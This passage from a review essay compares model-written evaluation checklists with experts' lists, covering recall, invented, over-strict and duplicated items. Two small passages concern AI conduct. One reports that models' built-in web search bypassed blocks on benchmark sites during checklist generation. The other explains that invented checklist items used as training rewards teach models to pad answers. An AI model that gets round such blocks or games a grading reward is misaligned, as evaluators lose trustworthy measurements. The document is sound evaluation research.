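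In the *RubricRAG* experiments, Dhole and Agichtein fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on physicians' checklists. On one set of HealthBench questions, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.31, but its score on the 0-to-9 measure of shared meaning fell from 0.52 to 0.48. The model had apparently learned to write like a physician without getting better at choosing what to test. The 0-to-9 measure is also imperfect, because its prompt has no rule for scoring two items that agree on the topic but disagree on the value.

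Embeddings can still save work as a first filter. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) uses embeddings to find the six generated items closest to each expert item, then uses a language model to decide whether any of them expresses the same requirement. A wrong version number does no harm at the first stage, because the language model can reject the item at the second. But if the true match isn't among the six, the study counts the requirement as missing. Precision uses a separate shortlist for each generated item, so a pair could in principle count towards one measure and not the other.

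### What a recall figure needs beside it

A statement such as "the checklist recovered half of the experts' requirements" is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule, preferably with the full prompt, and how many items on the other list each item can match. If matching depends on a similarity score, the reader also needs the measure and the threshold. A result that holds at several thresholds is stronger evidence than a result at one, especially since the scores have no natural cutoff between similar requirements and equivalent ones.

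The results may also depend on which model does the matching. Zhang and colleagues repeated their matching with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and the two models agreed on 85% of decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but models from the same family may well make the same mistakes. *The Coverage Selection Gap* uses the same model to write the checklists and to match them, so the model could too readily accept items in its own style. The paper acknowledges that nobody independently checked the matches.

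A human check is the most useful safeguard, and it should be reported in some detail. Zhang and colleagues had experts label 200 generated items as matching or not matching an expert item, and the experts agreed with the model on 79%. This raw figure includes agreement by chance. If the experts and the model each called 70% of the items unmatched, they would agree on 58% by chance, and 79% would correspond to a kappa of 0.5, which is moderate. The direction of the disagreements also matters, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it. If the model had wrongly rejected a match in every disputed case, the unmatched rate in the sample would be 21 percentage points too high, whereas errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

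The experts also started from generated items, so their check measures precision more directly than recall. To check recall, they would have to search the generated checklist for the requirements that the model recorded as missing.

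## How many of the experts' requirements are missed, and which ones?

Zhang and colleagues tested five checklist generators for *RubricBench* and found that the generated lists missed 46% to 74% of the requirements on the experts' lists. In other studies, the share missed ranges from 5% to 87%. Part of this variation reflects real differences in performance, because a model that researches a task before writing the checklist finds more of what experts want. But much of it comes from how strictly each study matches items and what its experts chose to write down.

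### Five generators on the same instructions

Annotators wrote the expert checklists in *RubricBench* from the instruction alone, without seeing either of the two responses in a pair, so they couldn't tailor an item to one of them. Two annotators wrote separate lists for each instruction. A senior reviewer then merged the lists, kept the items that had consensus, and removed any that were subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The team checked the merged lists for contradictions and overlaps, and tested some of them on model responses. The nine annotators included practitioners in the relevant fields and doctoral students in computer science.

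Most of the lists have four to six items, and none should have more than ten. Zhang and colleagues wanted the lists to include only conditions that a good response has to meet, so an item missing from the generated list is rarely optional. Both annotators presumably thought of it after reading the same instruction as the model.

| Generator | Average number of items | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% |
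| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% |

For an expert list of five items, these figures mean that TICK finds 1.3 of them on average and CheckEval finds 2.7.

Longer lists generally have higher recall, and the three longest have the three highest figures, but there are exceptions. TICK's lists have about two more items than RocketEval's and lower recall, and OpenRubric's lists are the longest but don't have the highest recall. Auto-Rubric's lists are three times as long as RocketEval's, but their recall is only five percentage points higher (40.4% against 35.4%). If each third of an Auto-Rubric list had an independent 35.4% chance of covering a given requirement, the whole list would cover about 73% of the requirements. Since it covers far fewer, most of the additional items must either repeat requirements already on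 the list or test things the experts didn't ask for.

The methods may also have used different models. In the accuracy tests, Zhang and colleagues ran RocketEval and Auto-Rubric with Gemini-3-Flash, and CheckEval with DeepSeek-v3.2. If the recall figures come from the same runs, some of the gap between CheckEval and the others could be due to the difference in models.

Asking the same model for more checklists doesn't seem to fill the gaps. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 32 lists per instruction, and the judges' accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. This may be because checklists from one model are consistent with each other but differ a good deal from those of other models, a finding Chen and colleagues cite from another study, GER-Eval. A model that misses a requirement once will then probably miss it again, though a second model might include it.

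### Specialist documents

*ExpertLongBench* has much longer expert lists for some of its tasks, and each list applies to a whole type of document instead of a single instruction. For three of these tasks, the researchers gave GPT-4o a short task description, asked it for a detailed checklist, and read the results by hand.

| Task | Expert items | Generated items | Of these, unsuitable or redundant |
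|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a legal case | 26 | 20 | 5 |
| Clinical note | 29 | 22 | 1 |
| Description of a molecule | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The researchers report omissions but no recall figure, though their counts set a rough ceiling on recall. If every generated item that is neither unsuitable nor redundant covers one expert item, recall is at most 15/26 (58%) for the legal summary, 21/29 (72%) for the clinical note and 5/6 (83%) for the molecule. The molecule list lacks two of the six expert items, the conjugate acid and the conjugate base, so its ceiling is actually 4/6 (67%). Recall could exceed these ceilings under a loose matching rule that lets one broad item count for several requirements. The researchers found three such broad items in the legal list, three in the clinical list and one in the molecule list.

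In the clinical checklist, GPT-4o misplaced one requirement rather than omitting it. It put the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming) under the history of the present illness, which is a different part of the note. A judge using that checklist would look for the chief complaint in the wrong section.

The omissions are unsurprising given how little GPT-4o's prompt specified. For the legal task, it asked for a clear and precise summary covering key facts, procedural history and significant rulings. Lawyers also expect such a summary to give the cause of action, the statute or constitutional provision behind it, and the remedy sought, none of which were in the prompt. In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote a statement of facts for a legal appeal and scored 6.2 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt and 32.5 when the prompt included the experts' checklist. The model could therefore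 supply more of the required content when told what was required. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well omit less.

PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the experiments in published papers, and each paper needs its own checklist. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of generating these checklists with two models. They compared the generated checklists with the experts' by how similar the items were in meaning and how close the resulting scores were. The augmented versions of the procedure brought the scores much closer to those from the experts' checklists, and the best version approached the human baseline, but the items became only modestly more similar.

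Two checklists can evidently produce similar scores while listing different requirements. A poor attempt at reproducing a paper tends to fail in many places at once, so almost any reasonable selection of items will show that it is poor. Similar scores are therefore good enough for ranking agents, but they give little assurance that a list covers any particular step. Hong and colleagues also found that the generated lists were biased towards high scores and adapted poorly to the field of the paper. Missing the harder, more specialised requirements could explain both findings. Another possible cause of the high scores is that the lists were often too fine-grained, since splitting easy requirements into many items also raises the score.

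### Items that name the topic but not the answer

In finance, an expert item often contains a figure, such as a company's leverage ratio on a given date. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter measure than most. An expert item counts as covered only if a generated item contains the same requirement and the same expected value. Three judge models decide this by majority vote.

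The payments example shows why the value is important. The item "The report states which version of the payments library the project uses" covers the same subject as R1, which requires version 5. But the item only checks whether the agent addressed that subject, so an agent that left the library at version 4 and reported this correctly would get a yes without meeting R1. A judge could make up for the missing value by finding the right answer itself. If it can't, it has little reason to reject a plausible wrong value.

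Lee and colleagues compared their method with five others on 50 questions from BigFinanceBench, 48 from FrontierFinance and 27 from Finance Agent Benchmark. The table gives the share of expert items that each method matched with the right value.

| Method | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinAutoRubric | 60.8% | 40.7% | 80.8% |
| Direct-Generate | 32.5% | 32.9% | 46.4% |
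| EvalAgent | 24.2% | 21.5% | 19.3% |
| Qworld | 24.1% | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| RocketEval | 22.2% | 17.1% | 28.0% |
| TICK | 20.5% | 13.4% | 19.0% |

Direct-Generate prompts a model once with the question and a cutoff date for the information an answer may use. EvalAgent gathers criteria from web pages, and Qworld works through different scenarios and perspectives on the question.

FinAutoRubric does far more work for each checklist. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searches for sources and runs calculations to establish every expected value. A model from another company, Claude Opus 5, then reopens each source and derives each value again. Without these reviews, coverage on BigFinanceBench drops from 60.8% to 41.9%. The expert checklists are public, so a model with web access could find them. To prevent this, the researchers blocked the sites that host the benchmarks. The models' built-in web search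 bypassed the block, so the researchers also audited every session for attempts to reach those sites.

When Lee and colleagues ignored the values and matched items on the demand alone, the five methods other than FinAutoRubric covered between 47% and 95% of the expert items. Qworld and EvalAgent covered more than FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks. Their checklists include more of the right topics, which is easier than finding the right answers. Despite this broad coverage, Qworld's response rankings matched those from the experts' checklists least well of the six methods on all three benchmarks.

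### The highest strict figure

The best result under a demanding procedure is a recall of 89.2%, reported in *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026). *DoGBench* tests whether agents can update a software product's documentation after a code change or user complaint. For 21 of its tasks, the researchers compared generated checklists with criteria collected independently from the software's maintainers.

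The checklists behind this figure draw on more than an instruction. A model first studies the code change and the rest of the project, with internet access, and collects evidence for each requirement. A model then compares several anonymous attempts at the task and checks whether their differences reveal anything missing from the draft checklist. Finally, a model from another family audits the list and debates any disputed items with the model that wrote it. The longest such debate that Liu and colleagues inspected ran to 28 messages after the opening audit. During its research, the first model may also find the documentation that people eventually published. It can't justify an item by that documentation alone, but it could still get the idea for the item there.

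These checklists are also long, with 16 items per task on average, and the recall figure gives more weight to higher-priority requirements. Weighting can change recall substantially. Under the loose matching rule, the generated payments checklist has an unweighted recall of 4/6 (67%), with R2 and R6 missing. If the four covered requirements each have a weight of 5 and the two missing ones each have a weight of 1, recall rises to 20/22 (91%). If the missing backup requirement has a weight of 5 and the other five each have a weight of 1, recall falls to 4/10 (40%). Priority weighting is sensible when the weights reflect what the experts care about, but weighted recall no longer measures the share of requirements that the checklist covers.

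### Why the figures can't be ranked

The absolute figures depend heavily on how a study defines a match, so they don't show that models write better checklists for documentation (89%) than for finance (41% to 81%) or everyday instructions (26% to 54%). TICK, one of two methods that appear in more than one study, has a recall of 26.3% in *RubricBench* and 13.4% on FrontierFinance. On the same FrontierFinance questions, its coverage is at least 47% if the definition of a match is changed so that the value no longer has to match.

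The experts' lists matter as much as the matching rule. FinAutoRubric covers 40.7% of the items on FrontierFinance and 80.8% on Finance Agent Benchmark, under the same rule and with the same models. According to Lee and colleagues, the FrontierFinance lists include many facts that the question doesn't request, and no generator can be expected to guess all of them. The *RubricBench* lists contain only a few agreed essentials, so a missed item there is more serious. (Whether the experts' own lists are right is a separate matter.)

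The ranking of the methods is more stable. RocketEval recovers more of the experts' requirements than TICK in *RubricBench* and on all three finance benchmarks. Comparisons within a study, where the lists and the matching rule stay the same, are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Which requirements go missing?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models handle stated requirements well but have trouble with implied ones, some of which come from the audience. For instance, an explanation of blockchain for somebody's grandparents should avoid jargon, even if the request doesn't forbid it. They support this conclusion with examples rather than separate recall figures for stated and implied requirements, so the pattern is plausible but the size of the difference is unknown.

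The more striking examples concern whether the response should do what the user asked. One user wants generic Java code that converts any SQL database query into the format of another database, "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The expert checklist requires the response to say so, define which queries it supports, and write code for those. The generated checklist includes "all the cases" as a firm requirement and adds a specific software library the user didn't request.

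Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' items require the response to notice that information is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's items check the arithmetic, so a response that assumes a rate of 3% passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number.

In a third case, a user requests fetishistic writing about a real celebrity. The expert checklist requires a brief, respectful refusal, but the generated one requires sensory detail and full compliance with the story. This is probably not an isolated error, since safety is also where judges using generated checklists fall furthest behind those using expert ones.

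Omitting a duty to refuse or to ask does more damage than omitting a requirement like the backup (R2). Without R2, a checklist passes a careless run but still scores a careful one fairly. If the duty to refuse is missing, the correct response will fail nearly every item, because all the other items assume that the response should comply.

The prompts cause some of these omissions. The OpenRubric prompt that Zhang and colleagues reprint calls for a checklist to judge whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives in the original instruction". A model that takes this literally would leave out any item saying that the response should not follow the instruction. A prompt that first tells the model to check whether the task is possible, safe and sufficiently specified might recover some of the missed requirements.

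Specialist facts go missing for a different reason. Dhole and Agichtein give the example of a woman who is about to give birth at a small rural health post with no surgical unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' checklist has 14 items. Qwen3-14B's has 10 and covers the main points: transfer to a hospital, the warning signs, and how to reach emergency services. It leaves out raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, massaging the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth, and the physicians' warning against manoeuvres that she can't perform on herself. The generated items are sensible, but most of them would suit almost any obstetric emergency, and a response could satisfy them without helping her much.

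### Do human headings or similar checklists help?

Giving the model a human starting point can reduce omissions. CheckEval starts from general criteria chosen by people, which Zhang and colleagues think probably explains why it has the highest recall in their comparison. Its recall is 6.3 points higher than OpenRubric's, even though its lists are slightly shorter. The two methods also differ in other ways, so these criteria may explain only part of the gap. OpenRubric's prompt has headings too, but they mostly sort the items by importance and don't suggest what to look for.

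FinAutoRubric allows a cleaner estimate. It includes a bank of reusable criteria for 200 kinds of financial task. Models draft the criteria from principles written by experts, and experts then screen them. When Lee and colleagues removed the bank but kept the principles, coverage on BigFinanceBench fell by about five points, from 60.8% to 56.0%. The bank helped most with projections and comparisons of valuations, where good work involves standard checks, and it didn't help with looking up financial figures.

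Another way to reduce omissions is to show the model what experts wrote for similar requests. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein search a collection of medical conversations for the 20 most like the new one and put the physicians' checklists for them into the prompt. The share of physicians' items without a counterpart on the generated list fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, but the generated items became more repetitive.

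That gain probably overstates the improvement. These shares seem to depend on word overlap, and a model that has just read 20 checklists by physicians will write more like a physician. The scores based on meaning, which combine recall and precision, rose much less.

| What the model saw | HealthBench, 300 conversations | HealthBench, hard set | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 |
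| Random examples | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Similar examples, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| Similar examples, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

"Reasoning" here means that the model wrote out intermediate thoughts before the checklist. It did so by default, so random examples should be compared with the third row. On the medical conversations, seeing any physicians' checklists adds about 0.03 to the score, and choosing similar examples instead of random ones adds only about 0.01 more. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning what such a checklist looks like. Switching off the reasoning adds about as much as choosing similar examples does. On ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions, random examples didn't help, and similar ones with reasoning raised the score by only about 0.01 over no examples.

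With similar examples in the prompt, the model added items to the checklist for the rural health post on preparing for transport, monitoring the mother and baby while they wait, and having a trained birth attendant present. These fit her situation much better than the earlier list did, but the checklist still lacked instructions for a cord that comes out first and for heavy bleeding after the birth.

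## How many items are invented, and is every unmatched item an error?

In *RubricBench*, between 54% and 76% of generated items match nothing on the experts' lists. Many of these items are relevant and binding, although Zhang and colleagues describe the unmatched items as irrelevant or non-binding and call their share the "hallucination rate". Ratings from the same study suggest that roughly 10% to 20% of generated items are invented. The other unmatched items include requirements that the experts left out, considered too minor to write down, or worded more precisely.

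### What the unmatched rate counts

An unmatched item is one with no equivalent on the expert list. The matching model doesn't receive the task instruction, so it can't determine whether the task calls for the item.

The last column of the table is a calculation, not a result from the study. It gives the unmatched rate for an ideal list of the same length. Such a list would cover each of five expert items (a typical number) exactly once, and its remaining items would cover other things.

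| Generator | Average number of items | Unmatched rate | Unmatched rate of an ideal list this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 54.1% | 0% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 68.7% | 66% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 72.6% | 68% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 74.1% | 21% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 76.2% | 62% |

For the three generators with long lists, the unmatched rate is therefore mostly a result of length. OpenRubric misses about half of the experts' requirements, yet its unmatched rate is only five points higher than that of a list of the same length that misses none. Length doesn't explain the unmatched rates of TICK and RocketEval, because their lists are about as long as the experts'.

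OpenRubric's prompt also makes unmatched items almost inevitable, because it requires a section of "Optional Criteria (Style & Quality)". The reviewers of the expert lists removed anything inessential.

### Four kinds of unmatched item

Under the same matching rule, six of the eight items on the generated payments checklist are unmatched. That is 75%, close to TICK's rate. But only one of the six is clearly invented. An unmatched item can be any of the following:

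- Unsupported: the task neither states nor implies it. The changelog entry (G6) is the clear case.
- Valid but missing from the expert's list: G7, about customers noticing downtime, is badly written because nobody could check it from the code. But a company does want its payments to keep working during an upgrade, and the engineer could well have included an item about this.
- Trivial: the requirement is fair, but nearly every competent output meets it. "The code is clean" (G5) is probably one of these.
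- Stricter than the task: the upgraded code has to cope with whatever errors version 5 can raise, but "error handling is robust" (G8) goes further. An agent that left some weak but unrelated error handling alone, as it should, could fail. G2, which insists on the dependency file, is also too strict.

The remaining unmatched item, G3, is a looser version of the engineer's two items about testing (R3 and R4), so it is badly worded rather than invented.

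Some of these classifications depend on facts missing from the instruction. If the project's contributor guide requires a changelog entry for every change, G6 is a valid requirement that the engineer forgot. If the agent only edits code and somebody else installs it later, G7 is irrelevant to the agent's task.

An example in *Soft-SVeRL* shows how a valid item can go unmatched. A user asks for two science fiction books with their authors and wants the response to end with "Happy Reading!" The reference checks, which a program can run, cover the number of books and the closing phrase. An item on whether the books are science fiction would match neither, although the user asked for that genre. *RubricBench*'s procedure, which uses people instead of a program, can have a similar effect. If only one of the two annotators thought of a valid requirement, the reviewer would have dropped it, and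 a model that listed it would lose precision.

### How many items does the task not call for?

The necessity ratings in *RubricBench* are more direct, because they compare each item with the instruction. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Haiku to rate how necessary each of 732 generated and 574 human-written items was, one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the user explicitly requested the item or that no correct answer could do without it, a 4 that the task implies it, a 3 that it is helpful but optional, and a 2 that it is tangential. A 1, labelled "Hallucinated / Irrelevant", covers constraints that contradict the instruction or are both unmentioned and unnecessary.

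The lowest grade went to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human-written ones. With samples this large, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, although items from the same list aren't fully independent. The lowest-grade rate is a much closer measure of invention than the unmatched rate, and it is much lower. Even if every item with the lowest grade was also unmatched, these items would make up only a quarter to a third of all unmatched items.

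The 10.1% for human-written items is suspicious, since a senior reviewer had already removed the inessential ones. Suppose that none of the human-written items were really invented, so that the rater wrongly gives the lowest grade to 10.1% of legitimate items. If $x$ is the true share of invented items among the generated ones and $s$ is the share of invented items that the rater catches, then

$$0.179 = s\,x + 0.101\,(1 - x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.078}{s - 0.101}$$

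$x$ is about 9% if the rater catches every invented item and about 20% if it catches half. Some of the experts' items may also be invented, in which case the rater wrongly flags fewer items and the 9% estimate rises towards 17.9%.

Generated items have an average grade of 3.68, and items written by human experts average 3.83. If we leave out the items with the lowest grade, the averages become 4.27 and 4.15, so the remaining generated items are rated as slightly more necessary than the experts'. Generated lists seem to contain a larger share of plainly unneeded items, along with a majority that the task does require.

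The averages also mean that at most about 20% of the generated items can have a grade of 2, because otherwise the overall average couldn't reach 3.68 even if all the other items had a 5. The rater therefore judged at least 62% of the generated items helpful, implied or essential. If these 732 items resemble those in the table above, at least 16% of RocketEval's items and 38% of Auto-Rubric's are unmatched even though the rater thought them helpful or better.

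The experts did not necessarily overlook that many requirements. The prompt tells the rater to ignore whether an item is specific or vague, so a vague version of an expert's item can get a 5 for necessity and still go unmatched. A rater that takes the user's instruction at face value may also approve a harmful item. For the impossible SQL converter, the user asked for code that handles "all the cases", so an item requiring this matches the request.

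### Strictness where it isn't needed

The same model rated how rigid each item is. Inflexible demands about surface form, such as word counts or exact phrasing, get a 5. Items about meaning that many answers could satisfy get a 3, and items too vague to enforce get a 1. A high rating isn't a fault in itself. If the user wants exactly three bullet points, an item requiring exactly three deserves a 5 for both rigidity and necessity.

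The worrying items are both rigid and unnecessary, and they make up 13.7% of the generated items and 8.4% of the human-written ones. Many of them presumably also have the lowest grade for necessity, so adding the 13.7% to the 17.9% would count them twice. The 13.7% also includes both strict versions of real requirements and strict demands that the model made up.

The correlation between rigidity and necessity is 0.31 for the human-written items and 0.13 for the generated ones. Experts tend to be slightly stricter about important items, while strictness in the generated lists is almost unrelated to importance. Both correlations are weak, but the difference fits the examples in which a model turned an incidental choice, such as a particular software library, into a requirement.

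### What people found when they read the lists

The evidence so far relies on a model's ratings. In *ExpertLongBench*, people read three checklists by GPT-4o and marked 8 of the 49 items (16%) as unsuitable or redundant. Some of the eight may be redundant rather than invented, so the share of invented items could be lower. The 16% figure is in the same range as the estimate from *RubricBench*, which is mildly reassuring, but three checklists by one model from 2024 can't establish a general rate.

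The clearest invention is the item about peer review of the legal summary. Peer review is good advice for a law firm, and GPT-4o probably picked it up from checklists meant for people. The prompt was for a checklist that covers "all essential aspects of the task", with no warning against adding steps the task doesn't include.

Such a warning may help, but it doesn't guarantee a checklist free of spurious items. *Soft-SVeRL* still lists them among the common failures of its checklists, although its prompt forbids any question that isn't absolutely essential, even if a yes would probably indicate a better response.

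### Why did RIFT's annotators object to so few lists?

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) report that annotators marked only 20% of generated checklists as misaligned or rigid. This is compatible with an unmatched rate of 54% to 76%, because the two figures measure different things. If a list has 15 sensible items and only five appear on the expert's list, its unmatched rate is 67%, but an annotator could find none of its items misaligned or rigid.

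The difference in units, however, makes the puzzle harder, because *RIFT* counts a list as faulty if it has a single bad item. If 17.9% of items were invented and they were spread at random, 69% of six-item lists and 92% of 13-item lists would contain at least one. Under the same assumption, a fault in 20% of lists would mean that only 2% to 4% of items were invented at those lengths. The sample has only about 30 generated lists, so the true share of faulty lists could be as high as 39%, but even then only about 8% of items in six-item lists would be invented.

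The label's definition probably explains part of this, since it covers lists with the wrong objective or needlessly strict requirements. A list about the upgrade with one stray item about a changelog arguably fits neither description. Qi and colleagues attribute the low agreement on this label to annotators' different thresholds for misalignment and strictness, and annotators with a high threshold would leave many small inventions unlabeled.

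Invented items may also cluster. If a model badly misreads a few requests and writes several wrong items for each, fewer lists contain an invented item than if the same number were spread at random.

The lists differ too. Two of the three sources in *RIFT* derive their requirements from actual responses, one from observed failures and the other by comparing preferred responses with rejected ones, so less guessing is needed. But two of the sources, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics, are closely related to generators in *RubricBench*, so the choice of lists is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

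### What an invented item does to a grade

Suppose an agent does everything the company asked and satisfies every item on the generated payments checklist except G6, because it adds no changelog entry. It scores 7/8. A second agent breaks the public interface, adds the changelog entry, and satisfies everything else. It also scores 7/8. With equal weights, the invented item has made an unrequested changelog entry worth as much as an interface that other programs depend on. Under the strict rule that every item must pass, the first agent fails outright for work that nobody asked it to do. (A checking program written by a model can likewise reject work that the task permits.)

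Invented items can also change which of two outputs wins. Suppose a checklist has two invented items, and each output has an even chance of satisfying each one, whatever its quality. An output that meets one more real requirement than its rival should win, but it ties with probability 1/4 and loses with probability 1/16, so it wins with probability 11/16.

Invented items probably do more harm than they would if outputs satisfied them at random. Long outputs are more likely than short ones to contain unrequested extras, so these items reward padding. When the grade is also a training reward, the model learns to add changelog entries, examples and disclaimers in case the checklist includes them. An invented item that no output can satisfy is less harmful in one respect, because it makes every score too low but leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, if the judge always answers no to the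 peer-review item, every summary loses the same amount.

The other kinds of unmatched item affect grades differently. A valid requirement that the experts missed makes the grade more accurate. Trivial items shrink the differences between outputs. For example, adding four items that every output passes to four real ones reduces a gap of 50 percentage points to 25. Over-strict items penalize only outputs that took another permitted approach, so they may do no harm for months and then fail the one agent that upgraded the project's own copy of the library. A high unmatched rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a checklist will distort grades.

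*Soft-SVeRL* gives some idea of how much checklist errors together affect training. With the larger of two judges, a model trained on checklists written by DeepSeek R1 scored 84.0% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and a model trained on the true constraints scored 86.6%. With the smaller judge, the scores were 82.4% and 85.9%. Invented items account for only part of these gaps of about three points, which also include the effects of omissions and every other fault. Part of the gap may even come from valid items that IFEval doesn't score, such as a requirement that the chosen books really are science fiction.

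### Measuring invention directly

A study of invented items should compare each item with the task instead of with another list. Annotators should judge whether the instruction entails the item, meaning that no output could carry out the instruction properly and still fail the item. They need to use ordinary knowledge of the field, because strict logical entailment is too demanding a test. For example, an instruction to upgrade a library doesn't logically entail that the program still runs afterwards, but people would expect it to.

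Annotators can make this judgment less subjective by looking for a counterexample to each item, meaning an acceptable output that would fail it. A counterexample to G6 is easy to find, since an upgrade can be correct without a changelog entry. Finding one for G2 takes some expertise, because the annotator has to know that projects sometimes keep their own copies of libraries. The backup requirement (R2) has no counterexample, because the instruction states it. If an item has a convincing counterexample, it isn't required, and the annotator can then record whether it is unsupported, optional, or a stricter version of a real requirement.

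The annotators should see the instruction and everything supplied with it, including the project's files, but not the expert checklist or any outputs. They should also rate expert items mixed in with the generated ones, without knowing which are which. *RubricBench* compares human-written and generated items in much the same way, and without that comparison the 17.9% would have looked like a direct measure of invention. Estimating a rate of 10% to within three percentage points would take about 400 items, or somewhat more because items from one list tend to share faults. Four hundred items is only 26 lists from OpenRubric or 63 from TICK.

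If the study also matches the items with an expert's list, each generated item falls into one of four groups:

| | Matches an expert item | Matches no expert item |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires it | Shared requirement | Missing from the expert's list, or worded too differently to match |
| The task doesn't require it | The expert made the same mistake | Invented, optional or over-strict |

*RubricBench* counts everything in the right-hand column as hallucination. A direct study would separate that column's two cells, and would also reveal any mistakes that experts and models share, which matching can't detect.

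Using a model as the annotator would be cheaper, but Dixit and Hosseini's results are a reason for caution. The five models disagreed widely about which of the physicians' items were faulty, although they agreed closely on whether a response satisfied an item, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Models evidently apply a requirement much more consistently than they judge whether it belongs on the list.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 marked 65.4% of the physicians' items as misaligned or rigid, using a definition that covered narrow requirements "not asked for by the prompt". The prompts come from clinicians, who are unlikely to spell out every warning that a good answer needs, so a model using this definition can count medical knowledge as an error. Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose prompt explicitly allowed for implied requirements, gave its lowest grade to only a tenth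 of the human-written items in *RubricBench*. The lists and the models also differ, so the wording can't account for all of that gap. Specialists would have to check a good sample of the labels before anyone relied on a model's count of invented items.

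## How are duplicated, bundled, vague and unverifiable items measured?

Duplicated, bundled and vague items are easier to find than omitted or invented ones, because a careful reader can often spot them from the checklist alone. To count omitted or invented items, researchers have to compare the checklist with the task or with an expert's list. To identify unverifiable items, the reader needs to know what evidence the judge will get, as well as what the checklist says.

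Engineers had rules against all four faults long before language models wrote checklists. The international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has a clause on the characteristics of individual requirements. According to Modern Requirements, a software vendor, these include being singular, unambiguous and verifiable. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines the same three terms. A singular requirement states one capability, characteristic, constraint or quality factor. An unambiguous one can be read only one way by all its intended readers. A verifiable one is worded so that someone can check it to the satisfaction of whoever approves the work. INCOSE also says that requirements in a set should not overlap and that each should be expressed "once and only once".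 These definitions don't include a method for counting faulty items.

### Duplicated items

In the payments example, the duplicates G1 and G2 give the library version twice the weight of the public interface. If someone merged them, an agent that only left the library at version 4 and an agent that only broke the interface would both score 6/7. (Under the strict rule that every item must pass, the duplicate makes no difference, because both agents fail anyway.)

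Dhole and Agichtein measure duplication by comparing every pair of items on a generated list. For a list of $K$ items $g_1, \dots, g_K$, a similarity measure $s$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{Redundancy@}t = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}\left[s(g_k, g_l) > t\right]$$

One measure of duplication is the share of item pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. When the model saw no example checklists, 48.5% of pairs were above a threshold of 0.1 and 12.6% were above 0.2. When it saw physicians' checklists for similar conversations, the shares rose to 66.3% and 17.0%.

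Like the study's other threshold figures, these probably depend on shared words, which are a poor sign of duplication. G1 and G2 are duplicates and score 0.40 on ROUGE-1. G4 ("The public interface is unchanged") and G5 ("The code is clean") are not duplicates, but they score 0.44 because they share "the" and "is". Any threshold low enough to catch the first pair would also catch the second.

Counting pairs also understates how serious a duplicate is. A list of eight items has 28 pairs, so if G1 and G2 are the only duplicates, redundancy is 1/28, or 3.6%, although a quarter of the items test the same thing. In a list of 16 items, one duplicate pair gives 0.8%.

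For the woman in labor at a rural health post, the model that had seen similar checklists wrote one item about calling for help and transfer and another about rapid escalation to a better-equipped facility, each worth 10 points. It also wrote a 10-point penalty for failing to emphasize transfer. A response that never mentions transfer therefore loses at least 30 points, on a list whose positive items total 57. Dhole and Agichtein found rewards paired with matching penalties in many other examples.

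The model may well have learned this from the physicians. Their list for the same conversation has four positive items about getting help or reaching a hospital, worth 37 of the 75 available points, plus a 10-point penalty for not advising her to call for help and prepare for transfer. The repetition isn't necessarily a mistake, since transfer probably matters more than anything else in her situation. But a single item with a large weight would make that priority explicit.

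### Finding duplicates by editing the response

Skalnes and colleagues test for redundancy by editing responses rather than comparing the items' wording. They have the model that wrote a response make the smallest edit that changes the answer to one item, from yes to no or from no to yes, without seeing the other items. A judge then grades the edited response, and the item counts as redundant if the answer to at least one other item on the same list has changed in the same direction. In the payments example, putting the library back to version 4 would usually change the answers to G1 and G2 together.

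They tried this on the HealthBench checklists from their matching experiments, which were written by physicians and three models. The physicians' lists were the most redundant. 53% of the items that the original response passed moved at least one other item, compared with 29% of the items it failed. Passed items were more redundant than failed ones on every list.

Skalnes and colleagues reworded penalties as positive requirements, which turned a reward and its matching penalty into duplicates. The physicians may have written those pairs deliberately, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of their items are superfluous.

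The test also counts items that depend on each other. If an edit removes the full test run (R3), the agent cannot have reported every failing test (R4), so both items change. They are different requirements, and RIFT's annotators would not have marked them as redundant. Two unrelated items can also change together if one sentence in the response satisfies both and the edit deletes that sentence.

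Edit size probably explains some of the gap between 53% and 29%, because a larger edit is more likely to affect something else. Making a passed expert item fail took 60 changed words on average, while making a failed one pass took 33.

Some items will also change because the judge is inconsistent, even though its answer was a majority of three. If each of nine other items had a 2% chance of flipping, at least one would flip in 17% of edits. The researchers could measure how often this happens by rewording the response without changing its content, and then subtract that rate.

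### Bundled items

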